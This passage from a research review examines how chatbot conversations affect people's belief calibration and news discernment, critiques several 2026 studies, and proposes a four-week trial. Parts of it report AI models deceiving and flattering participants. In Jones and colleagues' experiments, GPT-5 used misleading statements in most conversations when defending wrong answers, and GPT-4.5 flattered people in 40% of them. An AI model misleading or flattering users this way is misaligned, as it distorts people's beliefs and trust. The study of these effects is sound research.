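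The fourth experiment compared newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way, and belief fell by 14 points despite instructions to raise it. Whether a conversation improves calibration therefore depends partly on how developers trained the model, which users can't easily check.

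After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI might have misled them and used a second AI conversation to rebut its false claims. This correction lowered belief to about 6 points below its starting level. Everyone the researchers had misled received a correction before leaving, so the experiments can't show whether a false belief from a chatbot would also last two months.

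## Testing people again without the chatbot

A conversation with a chatbot can change what someone believes about one conspiracy theory for at least two months. To find out whether it also makes them better at judging other claims, researchers have to test them on new claims without the chatbot. Two studies from 2026 did this with news, one over a month and the other a week after a single session. Both report that chatbot users got worse at judging news by themselves, but neither clearly shows that the chatbot was the cause.

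### A month of judging headlines

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked adults in the United States and Britain to judge whether news items were real or fake. Each item was a headline with a picture, and AI had generated the fake ones. Participants came back for sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4, which all had the same three steps:

1. They judged four items without help, two real and two fake.
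2. They discussed the same four items with a chatbot for up to nine rounds each, then judged them again. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, could search the web, and had instructions to persuade people of the right answer.
3. They judged four new items without help.

Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21.3 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items in step 3 fell from session to session, and was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0.

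The paper's abstract gives these figures as 21% and 15.3%, which could be read as proportions rather than percentage points. A person who starts at 75% accuracy would end at about 60% after losing 15.3 percentage points, but at about 64% after losing 15.3% of their accuracy.

Nearly all of the decline was on fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items hardly changed. This looks more like a loss of discernment than just a greater tendency to answer "real", which should have raised accuracy on real items unless people were already getting nearly all of them right.

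The week 4 result comes from a test people took minutes after talking to the chatbot, not a month later. Step 1 is a better test of lasting change, because by week 4 people reached it after two weeks without the study's chatbot. In week 0, step 1 came before they had used the chatbot, so it gives a baseline. Accuracy in step 1 fell by 6.8 points between week 0 and week 4, which was not statistically significant (p = .127). The 95% confidence interval implied by that p-value runs from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of about 2. So there is no sign that participants learned to spot fakes, and it is unclear whether they got worse at it.

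Rani and colleagues suggest that tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot could explain the larger decline in step 3. By that point in a session, people had been through up to 36 rounds of discussion.

### Other explanations for the decline

The researchers acknowledge that the study had no group that did the same tasks without AI. People who judge similar headlines three times in a month, for $8 a session, might get careless even without a chatbot.

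The items in the last session may also have been harder. The researchers chose items at random and report no check that the sets were equally difficult. They spread 49 items across the three sessions, which would leave only about 16 for each, so a few unusually convincing fakes in the last set could produce much of the decline. The significance tests would not reveal this, because they accounted for differences between people but not between items. If everyone had drawn from the same pool each time, differences in difficulty would mostly have averaged out.

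Dropout is a smaller problem here. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks. The remaining 67 took part in every session, so a change in who took the test can't explain the decline.

The paper also looks for styles of conversation that helped people learn. People did better on fake items afterwards when the chatbot had asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29) and worse when it had asked how confident they were (−0.42). Guiding questions correlated even more strongly with accuracy before the conversations (0.46), so the chatbot probably asked more of them when people were already doing well. The researchers also examined 21 styles, and with that many, a few will show a correlation by chance. The negative correlation therefore doesn't establish that thinking about confidence harms judgment.

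Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 with every judgment, so the study could have measured calibration, but the paper reports no results for confidence. It includes three example conversations, and all three participants ended more confident than they began. One went from 50 to 100 on a real story about a plane crash. All three reached the right answer, but the examples don't show how confident they were about the next items they judged alone.

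The researchers have released the ratings, so others could look into this, but they would first have to decide how to interpret them. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, warns that a confidence slider is not necessarily a probability scale. Jones and colleagues' confidence ratings had the same problem.

The study offers one hint that people misjudged what they had learned. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 participants as "progressive learners", who began sceptical of the chatbot and later credited it with teaching them to spot false information. Overall accuracy among all 67 fell during this time, but the paper doesn't report accuracy separately for those 18. The classification also looks unreliable, because the paper uses the same quote from the same participant to illustrate two different types.

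### One session in three countries

In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment that did have a comparison group. They randomly assigned 4,282 people in the United States, India and Singapore to one of four groups. The false claims paired genuine photographs with misleading captions. One claim about India's new metro lines used a photograph from a story about train fares in Singapore.

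- One group saw links to sources.
- Another read a written explanation of what was wrong.
- A third talked to a chatbot, which asked about the picture, the caption and the source before giving its verdict.
- The control group saw unrelated news and no corrections.

Participants rated how true and how fake each claim seemed, both from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the two ratings into a discernment score, also from 1 to 5. Someone who rated a false claim 2 for "true" and 4 for "fake" would score 4.

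Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group averaged 3.27 and the control group 3.21. This was the largest gain of the three and the only statistically significant one, but it is tiny. The difference is 0.097 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen chatbot user would outscore a random member of the control group about 53% of the time. The paper compares each type of correction only with the control group, so the chatbot's small lead over the written explanation could be due to chance.

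All three corrections made people less willing to share false claims, by about 0.15 points on a five-point scale. This measure covered only false claims, so people may have become more careful or simply more reluctant to share anything.

The discernment score may have a similar weakness. It averages accuracy over all the claims, so if most were false, people could raise their score just by becoming more doubtful of everything. The paper describes all six items as fake news in one place but explains how true items were scored in another, so it is unclear how many were false.

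About a week later, people rated more claims without any help. The researchers matched 2,142 people across the two sessions, about half of those they had assigned. However, the figures for each country add up to only 2,046.

### How to read a difference-in-differences

The claims in the second session were partly different, so a lower score might only mean that they were harder. To allow for this, Jaidka and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in one group and subtracts the change in the control group:

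(chatbot later − chatbot earlier) − (control later − control earlier)

Anything that affects both groups equally, such as harder claims, cancels out. The method assumes that the groups would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. Random assignment makes this assumption reasonable, as long as similar people drop out of each group.

A negative result is easy to misread. In these invented examples, the control group's accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, and the chatbot group always starts at 80%:

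| What happens to the benefit | Chatbot group later | Change in chatbot group | Difference-in-differences | Final lead over control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of it lasts | 65% | −15 | −10 | 10 points ahead |
| It disappears | 55% | −25 | −20 | Level |
| It turns into harm | 50% | −30 | −25 | 5 points behind |

The difference-in-differences is negative in all three rows, but the chatbot leaves people worse off than the control group only in the last row. To tell these cases apart, we have to add the difference-in-differences to the chatbot group's initial lead over the control group.

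In the real experiment, the difference-in-differences for the chatbot was −0.100. The chatbot group had started 0.062 points ahead of the control group, so a result of −0.062 would mean only that its lead had disappeared. Taken at face value, −0.100 means that chatbot users ended up about 0.04 points behind.

The estimate is far too uncertain to support that. Its standard error is 0.059, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.22 to +0.02, a range that includes harm, a benefit that disappeared and a benefit that lasted in full. The result was not significant (p = .090), and the researchers calculate that a study of this size would detect a true effect as large as their estimate only 49% of the time. The initial lead of 0.062 is also based on everyone in the first session, including people who never came back.

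Discernment fell most in the chatbot group and barely changed in the groups given links (+0.017) or written explanations (−0.014). Jaidka and colleagues take this as a sign that interactive corrections produce shallow learning. But the chatbot group had also gained the most, since links had raised discernment by only 0.013 and explanations by 0.028. If every group had just lost its gain, the chatbot group would still have shown the largest decline.

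### Repeated claims and differences between countries

In the second session, some people saw a claim they had already seen in the first. The researchers analysed repeated and new claims separately, because people may do well on a repeated claim by remembering the correction, while new claims test whether they learned how to check claims. The table shows the chatbot's results relative to the control group.

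| | United States | India | Singapore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain straight after the conversation | 0.055 | 0.054 | 0.069 |
| Change over the following week | −0.007 (p = .94) | −0.163 (p = .075) | −0.145 (p = .24) |
| On repeated claims | Rose by 0.45 | Fell | Fell |
| On new claims | No clear change | Fell by a similar amount | Rose slightly |

In the United States, people in all three correction groups improved on repeated claims by roughly half a point more than the control group. The paper treats this as a general benefit of seeing a claim twice, but the control group also saw claims twice, so a general benefit should have cancelled out. It seems more likely that Americans remembered the corrections, which would mean that part of the benefit lasted. However, only a small minority of the American sample saw a repeated claim.

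The decline in Singapore came from repeated claims, on which the chatbot group got worse relative to the control group. India is the only country where the chatbot group also declined on new claims, so it is the only one with any sign that the chatbot harmed people's general ability to judge news. The strongest Indian result, a fall of about half a point, is measured from each person's last false claim in the first session. Measured from their first-session average, the fall is 0.163 and not significant.

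The researchers found no evidence that the effect differed between countries (p = .77), which supports using the combined estimate and is a reason not to rely heavily on the result from India. They interpret the general decline in India and the narrower one in Singapore as support for the same conclusion. But they ran more than 30 comparisons of this kind, and the three countries showed three different patterns, which we would also expect from chance.

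### Confidence after the chatbot has gone

Neither study shows whether users' accuracy drops back but their confidence stays high once the AI is gone, as in the first section's worked example. Jaidka and colleagues report confidence only for the first session, where the chatbot made no significant difference overall. Chatbot users averaged 3.86 out of 5, and the control group averaged 3.88.

In India, the chatbot group was slightly less confident than the control group (3.98 vs. 4.09). The researchers suggest that seeing counter-evidence made people appropriately less certain. This is possible, since India had the most confident participants of the three countries and the lowest discernment scores. But this difference was the only significant result among nine within-country comparisons.

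*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from a related experiment at the same university. The researchers randomly assigned 640 Americans to unrelated news or to one of two versions of an AI fact-checking system. One version gave a verdict with its evidence, and the other guided people through ways of checking the claim. The researchers tested everyone again ten days later without the system.

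| | AI gives a verdict | AI guides the checking | Unrelated news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy straight afterwards | 84.0% | 83.5% | 59.1% |
| Accuracy ten days later, same claims | 57.5% | 58.3% | 49.3% |
| Accuracy ten days later, new claims | 60.8% | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Confidence straight afterwards (1–5) | 4.43 | 4.38 | 3.80 |
| Confidence ten days later, same claims (1–5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.85 |

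Using the AI made people much more confident, but ten days later their confidence had fallen back along with their accuracy. On the claims they had checked, they were slightly less confident than the control group but were still right more often. This is only limited reassurance, because a five-point scale can't show whether confidence matched accuracy, and the paper doesn't separately report confidence on new claims, where false confidence would do more harm.

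### Erosion or a benefit that doesn't last

"AI use erodes judgment" can mean that people become worse than they were before, worse than people who did not practise, or worse than people who practised without AI. Trattner gives an invented example in which people later score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising alone and 60% after no practice. Practising with AI helps them, but no more than practising alone would have. A study would need both comparison groups to show this.

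Rani and colleagues compared people only with their earlier selves, with no separate comparison group, so they can't say what caused the decline. Jaidka and colleagues compared people with a group that got no corrections, and could not tell whether people had been harmed or had only lost a benefit.

The fact-checking experiment by Churina and colleagues provides clearer evidence. On new claims, people who had used the AI did about as well as people who had read unrelated news. For those who got verdicts, the difference was 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 points either way. One session therefore probably didn't cause a loss as large as the 15.3-point decline in the month-long study, but it could have caused a smaller one. On the claims people had checked, the same group's difference-in-differences was −18.8 points because its lead over the control group shrank from 27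 points to 8.

For news, the evidence that the benefit mostly doesn't last is much stronger than the evidence that AI use erodes judgment. None of the three studies followed regular chatbot users for weeks alongside people without a chatbot, so AI use could still erode judgment gradually.

The evidence that practising with AI harms later performance without it is stronger in mathematics, where studies compare AI users with people who practised alone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people practise fractions with or without GPT-5, then removed it without warning. In the second experiment, which fixed a problem with exclusions in the first, people who had practised with the AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had practised alone. AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers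 did worst, at 65%, but they had chosen to use it that way and may have differed from the others in other respects. A high-school trial by Bastani and colleagues, summarised in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), found that unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved practice results by 48% but lowered exam results by 17% compared with students who had no access.

These experiments show that people who let an AI do the work can miss practice they would otherwise have had. They don't show that people lost skills they already had. Liu and colleagues tested people only minutes after removing the AI. The results apply to news only if people would otherwise have checked claims themselves, and many would have scrolled past.

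Churina and colleagues found that people who had checked a claim by themselves got 77% of the new claims right ten days later, far more than any other group. But the researchers recruited this group separately, and only 46% of its members came back, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. Those who returned may have been the most motivated. People in this group had also been free to use any tools in the first session, which could have included a chatbot.

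### Whether it is fair to take the AI away

An obvious objection to all these tests is that people will keep using chatbots. We don't usually judge a calculator by how well its owner does long division without it. If a chatbot raises people's accuracy by 21 points and is always available, their accuracy with it seems to be what counts, and a test without it measures how they perform in a situation they will rarely face.

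The objection is right about many tasks. Trattner argues that unaided skill matters most when people use a tool repeatedly, could learn the skill, are likely to face similar situations without equivalent help, and would suffer from mistakes. Judging news often meets these conditions.

One reason to keep the skill is that the AI may be wrong. The month-long study excluded this problem by first trying the chatbot on 55 items and removing the six it misjudged, where people would have needed their own judgment.

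This argument has limits, however. Suppose an AI is right 89% of the time, as it was on those 55 items, and a user mistakenly rejects 5% of its right answers. The user loses about 4.5 right answers in every hundred questions and has to catch at least 40% of the AI's errors to make up for them. Many people can't. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who consulted the chatbot still followed about 80% of its wrong advice. The more accurate the AI is, the better a person's own judgment has to be before overruling it helps.

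People may also have to work without the AI. Doctors who use AI to find growths during colonoscopies still do some examinations without it. In an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Trattner discusses, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided examinations before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Like the month-long news study, this comparison over time can't rule out other causes of the drop, but it shows why a hospital would want to test its doctors without the tool.

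The best reply to the objection is that people who have an AI don't always ask it. They see far more headlines than they will ever check, so they have to decide unaided which ones to ask about. People who know they can no longer spot fakes can check whatever matters to them, but those who have lost the skill without noticing will see no reason to check. Unaided tests are therefore fairer as tests of calibration than as tests of skill, and researchers who use them should ask people how likely their answers are to be right.

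Trattner points out that researchers can take away the chatbot but still let people use ordinary web search or a set of sources, as long as they report which. A test with these aids measures a different ability from a test with no help, and probably one closer to what people need when they come across a doubtful story.

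## What the studies have in common, where they differ and where they can mislead

A test without the AI can show whether people's own calibration has changed, but only if researchers score calibration on that test. The table compares the main experiments on this and five other features.

| Experiment | Exposure to the AI | Real conversation | Right answers known | Confidence recorded | Calibration scored | Later test without the AI |
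| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | One session | No | For factual claims | Yes | No | No |
| Steyvers and colleagues | One session, 40 answers | No | Yes | Yes, in the AI's answer | Yes | No |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | One session, six questions | No | Yes | In one of five experiments | No | No |
| Batista and Griffiths | One session, three rounds | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
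| Jones and colleagues | One session, five conversations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fernandes and colleagues | One session, 20 problems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 13 hours on a task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ming | Three sessions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues | One session, 40 questions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Straight afterwards |
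| *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* | 100 images | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Straight afterwards |
| Costello and colleagues (2024) | One conversation | Yes | For nearly all theories | Yes | No | Same belief, up to two months later |
| Jaidka and colleagues | One session | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A week later |
| Churina and colleagues | One session | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Ten days later |
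| Rani and colleagues | Three sessions over a month | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not reported | No | In every session |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations over three weeks | Yes | Mostly not | Yes | No | No |

No experiment in the table combines real conversations, a calibration score and a later test without the AI. Fernandes, Zhang and Ming scored calibration only while people had access to the AI. The two experiments that scored it afterwards used classifiers that displayed labels or numbers, and tested people straight away. The news experiments that tested people days or weeks later scored accuracy or discernment instead. Rani et al. and Ibrahim et al. spread people's use of the AI over weeks, but neither reports a calibration score.

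Limited resources are part of the reason. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and found that most see value in experiments on people, but many lack the time, money or participants to run them. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that in long experiments, people drop out when sessions are scheduled, and may use the AI differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations. Records of everyday use avoid both problems, but they can't show what caused a change, and AI companies hold most of them.

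A study with all the missing features could still go wrong, because several common errors can make calibration appear to change when it hasn't.

### Picking questions by confidence

Jones and colleagues chose the questions for each conversation by how confident people had been in their first answers, which leads to regression to the mean. A confidence rating depends partly on what the person thinks and partly on passing influences, such as misreading the question or moving the slider carelessly. A person's lowest rating out of many is probably low for both reasons. Because the passing influences are unlikely to recur, the person's next rating for that question will tend to be higher, even without a conversation.

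Write *x* for the first rating, *m* for the average rating across all questions and *r* for the correlation between two ratings of the same questions. The expected second rating is then roughly

*m* + *r*(*x* − *m*)

In these experiments, *m* was about 65%. Nobody answered twice without advice, so *r* is unknown. The table shows the results of the first experiment under two assumed values of *r*.

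| Questions | First rating | Expected second rating without advice, *r* = 0.8 | Expected second rating without advice, *r* = 0.5 | Actual rating after the conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most confident | 91% | 86% | 78% | 86% |
| Least confident | 21% | 30% | 43% | 76% |

The conversations raised people's confidence on the questions they had been least sure about by far more than regression to the mean would. Regression could explain the whole fall from 91% to 86% on the questions they had been most sure about. If *r* is as low as 0.5, confidence on those questions would have fallen further without the conversations.

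The researchers' chance baseline doesn't solve this, because it assumes the first rating was accurate. In the third experiment, where people began almost certain of their final answer, the baseline implies that about 2.8% would have changed it anyway. The true share was probably higher, though surely far below the 67% who gave in to the adviser with a perfect record.

Researchers can measure regression to the mean directly by having a group answer again without advice, as they did with the control group in the 2024 conspiracy experiments. They can also ask for two ratings before the conversation, then use one to choose the questions and the other as the baseline.

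### Hard and easy questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed that random error in people's ratings can produce both overconfidence and underconfidence in the same data, even if their underlying judgments are accurate.

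Suppose half the questions on a test are hard and half are easy, and a person has a 60% chance of getting each hard one right and an 80% chance on each easy one. The person senses these chances correctly, but a fifth of the time they report 80% when they mean 60%, or the reverse. Their average confidence is 64% on the hard questions, which is 4 points too high, and 76% on the easy ones, which is 4 points too low. Over the whole test, confidence and accuracy are both 70%. If an AI made the hard questions as easy as the rest, this person would go from no overall error to 4 points of underconfidence, even though their ability to judge their own answers hadn't changed.

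A biased choice of questions can create overconfidence across the whole set, although random error of this kind doesn't. Jones and colleagues wanted questions that people would find hard. In a trial with 90 students, average accuracy was 47%, and only 19% answered the canoe question correctly. If people do much worse than chance on a question with two options, the question is misleading them, and anyone who trusts their intuition will look overconfident. The result is weak evidence of how overconfident the same people are about ordinary questions.

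Researchers can address this by drawing questions at random from a defined subject and giving people with and without the AI equally difficult sets. *User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection* (2023) describes a simple way to balance difficulty. The researchers divided 40 news articles into two batches, each with ten real and ten fake. One group saw the first batch without an algorithm's warnings and the second batch with them, and the other group had the reverse. Any difference in difficulty between the batches then affects both conditions equally. A similar rotation would have shown whether the later questions were harder or easier in the experiments by Li and colleagues and Rani and colleagues.

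### What a confidence rating means

The same number can mean different things on different scales:

| Experiment | Bottom of the scale | What a rating of 60 means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jones and colleagues | 0, which the researchers treat as having no idea which of two answers is right | An 80% chance of being right |
| Batista and Griffiths | 0, "Certainly Incorrect" | A 60% chance of being right |
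| Li and colleagues | 51, the lowest rating people could give | A 60% chance of being right |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 0, in reply to "How confident are you about your answer?" | Unclear |

A person who rates their confidence in every answer at 60 and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated if 0 on the scale means "Certainly Incorrect", but 20 points overconfident if 0 means having no idea.

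The limits of a confidence scale can also add some overconfidence to the average, even if people know they are guessing. Li and colleagues' participants could not report less than 51%, so when they were guessing, a careless movement of the slider could only raise their reported confidence.

Asking people how confident they are can also change their answers. In the film experiments, 17% of responses were "I don't know" when people had no AI, no money at stake and a confidence question after each answer. When Marcoccia and colleagues dropped the confidence question in the next experiment, the figure was 32%. They suspected that the question had encouraged people to guess. The two experiments used different participants, so this is weak evidence. Leaving out the confidence question for a random half of the participants would be a better test.

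For calibration, the safest wording asks for the probability that the answer is right, labels both ends of the scale and tells people which probability corresponds to a pure guess. Researchers sometimes neglect these basics. One researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues complained that peers invent a scale from 0 to 100 without establishing what it measures.

### How little a short test can show

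Suppose someone has a 60% chance of getting each question right. On a test of *N* questions, the standard error of their measured accuracy is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / *N*)

If a person's true accuracy is 60%, their score on a 20-question test has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so they could easily score 50% or 70%. The change between two such tests has a standard error of about 15 points, because both scores are noisy. Even if their confidence stayed the same, this person could seem to become 15 points more or less overconfident by luck.

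| Number of questions | Standard error of one person's accuracy, in points | Standard error of a change between two tests, in points | Expected reliability term for a perfectly calibrated person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 24 | 35 | – |
| 20 | 11 | 15 | 0.048 |
| 40 | 8 | 11 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 5 | 7 | 0.010 |
| 200 | 3 | 5 | 0.005 |

If people's true changes typically differ by about 5 points, only about 9% of the variation in changes measured with a pair of 20-question tests would be real, and the rest would be noise. Someone who used these tests to identify people harmed by a chatbot would mostly select people whose results got worse by chance.

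Averages across people are more reliable than individual scores. Rani and colleagues tested people on only four new items at a time, far too few to judge one person. Averaging across 67 people reduces this kind of noise from 24 points to about 3, but not if everyone gets the same few unusual items.

The last column shows a different problem, which averaging over people doesn't remove. The reliability term of the Brier score squares the gap between confidence and accuracy, so chance gaps in either direction make calibration look worse. For a perfectly calibrated person, its expected value is

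(1/*N*) Σ *fₖ*(1 − *fₖ*)

where *fₖ* is each confidence level the person uses. The table assumes five levels, from 50% to 90%. With 20 questions, the person's expected score is 0.048, which is what someone who was 22 points overconfident on every answer would get on an endless test.

The size of this bias depends on how people use the confidence scale. If the same person later gave 90% confidence on every question and was right 90% of the time, the expected score would fall from 0.048 to 0.0045. Their calibration would appear to have improved tenfold, even though it was perfect both times.

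The calibration error that Li and colleagues used has the same weakness. They sorted each person's 40 answers per stage into four groups by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. With ten answers in each group, a perfectly calibrated person would score about 0.10 instead of 0.

Researchers can correct the reliability term by subtracting *oₖ*(1 − *oₖ*)/(*nₖ* − 1) from each squared gap, where *oₖ* is the share of correct answers in a group and *nₖ* is the number of answers in it. The correction works only for groups with at least two answers. Researchers can also pool everyone's answers before grouping them, which makes the groups much larger.

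Pooling can hide opposite errors. If half of a group is 20 points overconfident and the other half is 20 points underconfident, the average error is zero. If an AI then raises everyone's confidence by 10 points, the average shows 10 points of overconfidence. This looks like harm to the whole group, but the underconfident half has become better calibrated. Li and colleagues' participants may have been affected in a similar way, with the same shift in confidence helping some and harming others.

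It is therefore worth reporting results separately for people who began overconfident and those who began underconfident. Researchers should classify people with one set of questions and measure the change with another. Otherwise, those who looked most overconfident because of bad luck will seem to improve most.

### Practice and dropout

Taking a test several times can change people whether or not they use an AI. They may grow more comfortable with the format, or get bored and careless. Li and colleagues found that accuracy stayed flat over 120 questions and took this as preliminary evidence against a learning effect. But practice can make people more confident without making them more accurate. To rule this out, a calibration study needs a group that takes the same tests on the same dates without the AI.

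The AI may also change during a session. Jones and colleagues let the model see its earlier conversations with the same person, and it abandoned the answer it was supposed to defend in 0.8% of first conversations but 9.0% of fifth ones. They suggest that models follow instructions less well as the text they must track gets longer. Part of the rise came from the design of the third experiment, in which the last conversation always had the AI argue against a person's correct answer. Researchers can detect such changes in the AI's behavior only if they keep the transcripts.

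Dropout distorts the results if different kinds of people leave each group. Those who feel lost may leave first, which would make the remaining group look more confident or more capable. In Batista and Griffiths's study, the groups did not differ significantly in how many people gave a final guess at the rule, but they differed clearly in how many rated their confidence in it. Some people guessed and left before the rating. The researchers had planned to exclude incomplete cases, but instead recovered partial answers from the conversations to reduce the imbalance.

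One way to check how much missing answers could change a result is to fill them in with unfavourable guesses. If everyone who saw random sequences but gave no final rating had kept their original confidence, that group's confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points on average, instead of 56.8. Such guesses would overturn the smaller effects in the news experiments much more easily, especially since about half of Jaidka and colleagues' participants were missing from the second session.

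People can also end up in the wrong group without leaving the study. Jones and colleagues compared human and AI advisers, and moved people to the AI group if no human partner turned up within three minutes. Those people made up 66 of the 141 in the AI group, and they may have differed from the rest, for example by taking part at quieter times of day. The AI's advantage remained when the researchers excluded them.

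### Guessing the purpose and having nothing at stake

Participants who work out what a study is about may change their behavior. Jones and colleagues told people before the experiment that it would involve some deception, and urged them to think critically about what the adviser said. People at home get no such briefing, so they may be less wary. Asking for the same confidence rating just before and after a conversation is also a strong clue that the researchers expect the rating to change.

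Giving the comparison group as many conversations and ratings helps because both groups then get the same clues about the study's purpose. Researchers can also mix the important questions with unrelated ones and ask people at the end what they thought the study was testing.

People may also put little thought into a test when nothing depends on it. Only one experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues recorded confidence. If we treat its ratings as probabilities, the AI raised overconfidence by about 64 points when no money was at stake and by about 52 points when money was at stake. A study with no money at stake would have found the same direction of effect but exaggerated its size.

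A bonus helps only if people can affect whether they get it. Li and colleagues offered $2 for each stage in which a person answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. Someone who was right 64% of the time, the average without the AI, had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of earning it in any given stage. Copying the AI on every question would not have earned it either, because the AI was right only 80% of the time.

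A bonus based on the Brier score also rewards honest confidence ratings, but only weakly, because misstating a belief by 10 percentage points worsens the expected score by 0.01. The researchers should therefore also tell participants, in plain words, that honest ratings earn the highest expected bonus.

### Models that change before the results appear

OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 before Jones and colleagues finished their experiments, so they used GPT-5 in the last one. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. When it had to defend a wrong answer, GPT-5 used misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5, and never openly gave up. The participants changed at the same time, from students to adults recruited online. Differences between the last experiment and the earlier ones could therefore come from the model, the people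 or the changes in design.

This matters for calibration because flattery was correlated with successful persuasion in these conversations, even after the researchers controlled for people's initial confidence and whether the AI's claim was true. They did not randomize flattery, so it may not have caused the persuasion. But if it did, a result about how much people trust "AI" would depend on which version they talked to.

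How people respond to a flattering or hedged answer probably changes more slowly than how often a particular model gives one. Researchers can make their findings last longer by recording the accuracy, tone and length of the answers people saw, and by analysing the effects of those features directly. They can also use a model with public weights, which nobody can withdraw. In most of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues showed people stored answers, so others could repeat those experiments exactly. But a study of conversations would need to keep the model itself, because stored answers don't allow follow-up questions.

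## A study that would measure the long-run effect

To measure the long-run effect directly, researchers would have to control who uses an AI for several weeks and then test everyone's calibration without it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, suggested a simple version in its essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). This version would test whether people get better or worse at answering questions on a topic after talking to an AI about related topics. If they get systematically worse, according to the essay, the AI may be misleading them. But they might also get worse because they let the AI do the thinking and practised less, so a study would need comparison groups to separate these explanations.

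Mitchell and colleagues argue for measuring over longer periods in general, because most safety tests examine one conversation at a time and some harms show up only across many. In their example, a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may just be curious about the subject, while a user who mentions them once a week for ten weeks may be in trouble. They include gradual changes in people's beliefs among the effects that tests of single conversations can miss.

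The design below is a proposal, and nobody has carried it out. Other researchers have already tried most of its parts separately.

### Four groups for four weeks

The researchers would recruit adults who already use chatbots and randomly assign each person to one of four groups:

| Group | Tools allowed | Three 20-minute sessions a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary AI | A current chatbot, for anything they like | Research set topics with the chatbot |
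| Modified AI | The same chatbot, changed to express as much doubt as its accuracy warrants | Research set topics with the chatbot |
| Web search | A search engine without AI summaries, and no chatbot | Research set topics by searching |
| No AI | No chatbot | Do unrelated tasks |

Each person would pick eight topics, such as housing costs or vaccine safety, from a menu. The researchers would randomly choose four of the eight for the person to look into. The other four would show how much the person's beliefs changed on topics they hadn't looked into.

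Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They had 1,147 people in Britain research two of four political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. On the topics they researched, people came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by nearly the same amount with either tool. Without the search group, the improvement would have been credited to the chatbots rather than to spending about 20 minutes looking things up.

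A trial at Google DeepMind shows why a group without AI matters too. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot had access to earlier conversations in one group, to each person's survey answers in another, and to neither in the third. In all three groups, people came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. The researchers attributed these changes to repeated exposure rather than personalisation.

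Even that conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. Every participant used an AI, so the trial can't separate the effect of talking to a chatbot five times from the effect of filling in the same questionnaire five times. The no-AI group would make it possible to separate those effects.

The modified chatbot should differ from the ordinary one in only one way, which is hard to achieve. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made a chatbot warmer or colder by directly adjusting its internal calculations, a method called steering. When simulated users asked the steered model to change its style, it moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 3.9 to 4.5 points for models given only written instructions. But steering also changed the model's sycophancy score, which was 36.9%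 at the coldest setting and 88.6% at the warmest. Researchers who taught a chatbot to hedge would therefore have to check that it hadn't also become less accurate or more agreeable. Steering also requires a model with public weights, which may be weaker than the chatbots people normally use.

The same trial gives a reason to run the study for weeks. People who talked to a warm chatbot every weekday for four weeks became more inclined to seek AI companionship than people who talked to a cold one, by about 6 points out of 100. In a separate group that had only one conversation, the chatbot's warmth made no significant difference a month later.

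If the study recruits existing users, the no-AI group would show what happens when people stop using AI for a month, which may not be the reverse of what happened when they started. If chatbots made people overconfident in their first few months and the habit stuck, a month without them might change nothing, and researchers could wrongly conclude that AI has no effect. Researchers could add a group of people who have never used a chatbot and give half of them access, but such people are increasingly rare and probably differ from everyone else.

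### What people would answer

Everyone would take a test at the start, after two weeks, after four weeks and again four weeks later. In that last month, they could use whatever tools they liked. Each test would have 60 statements, about half of them true, and people would give the probability that each one is true:

- 20 would be settled facts from many unrelated subjects.
- 20 would be about events that will or won't happen within the next month.
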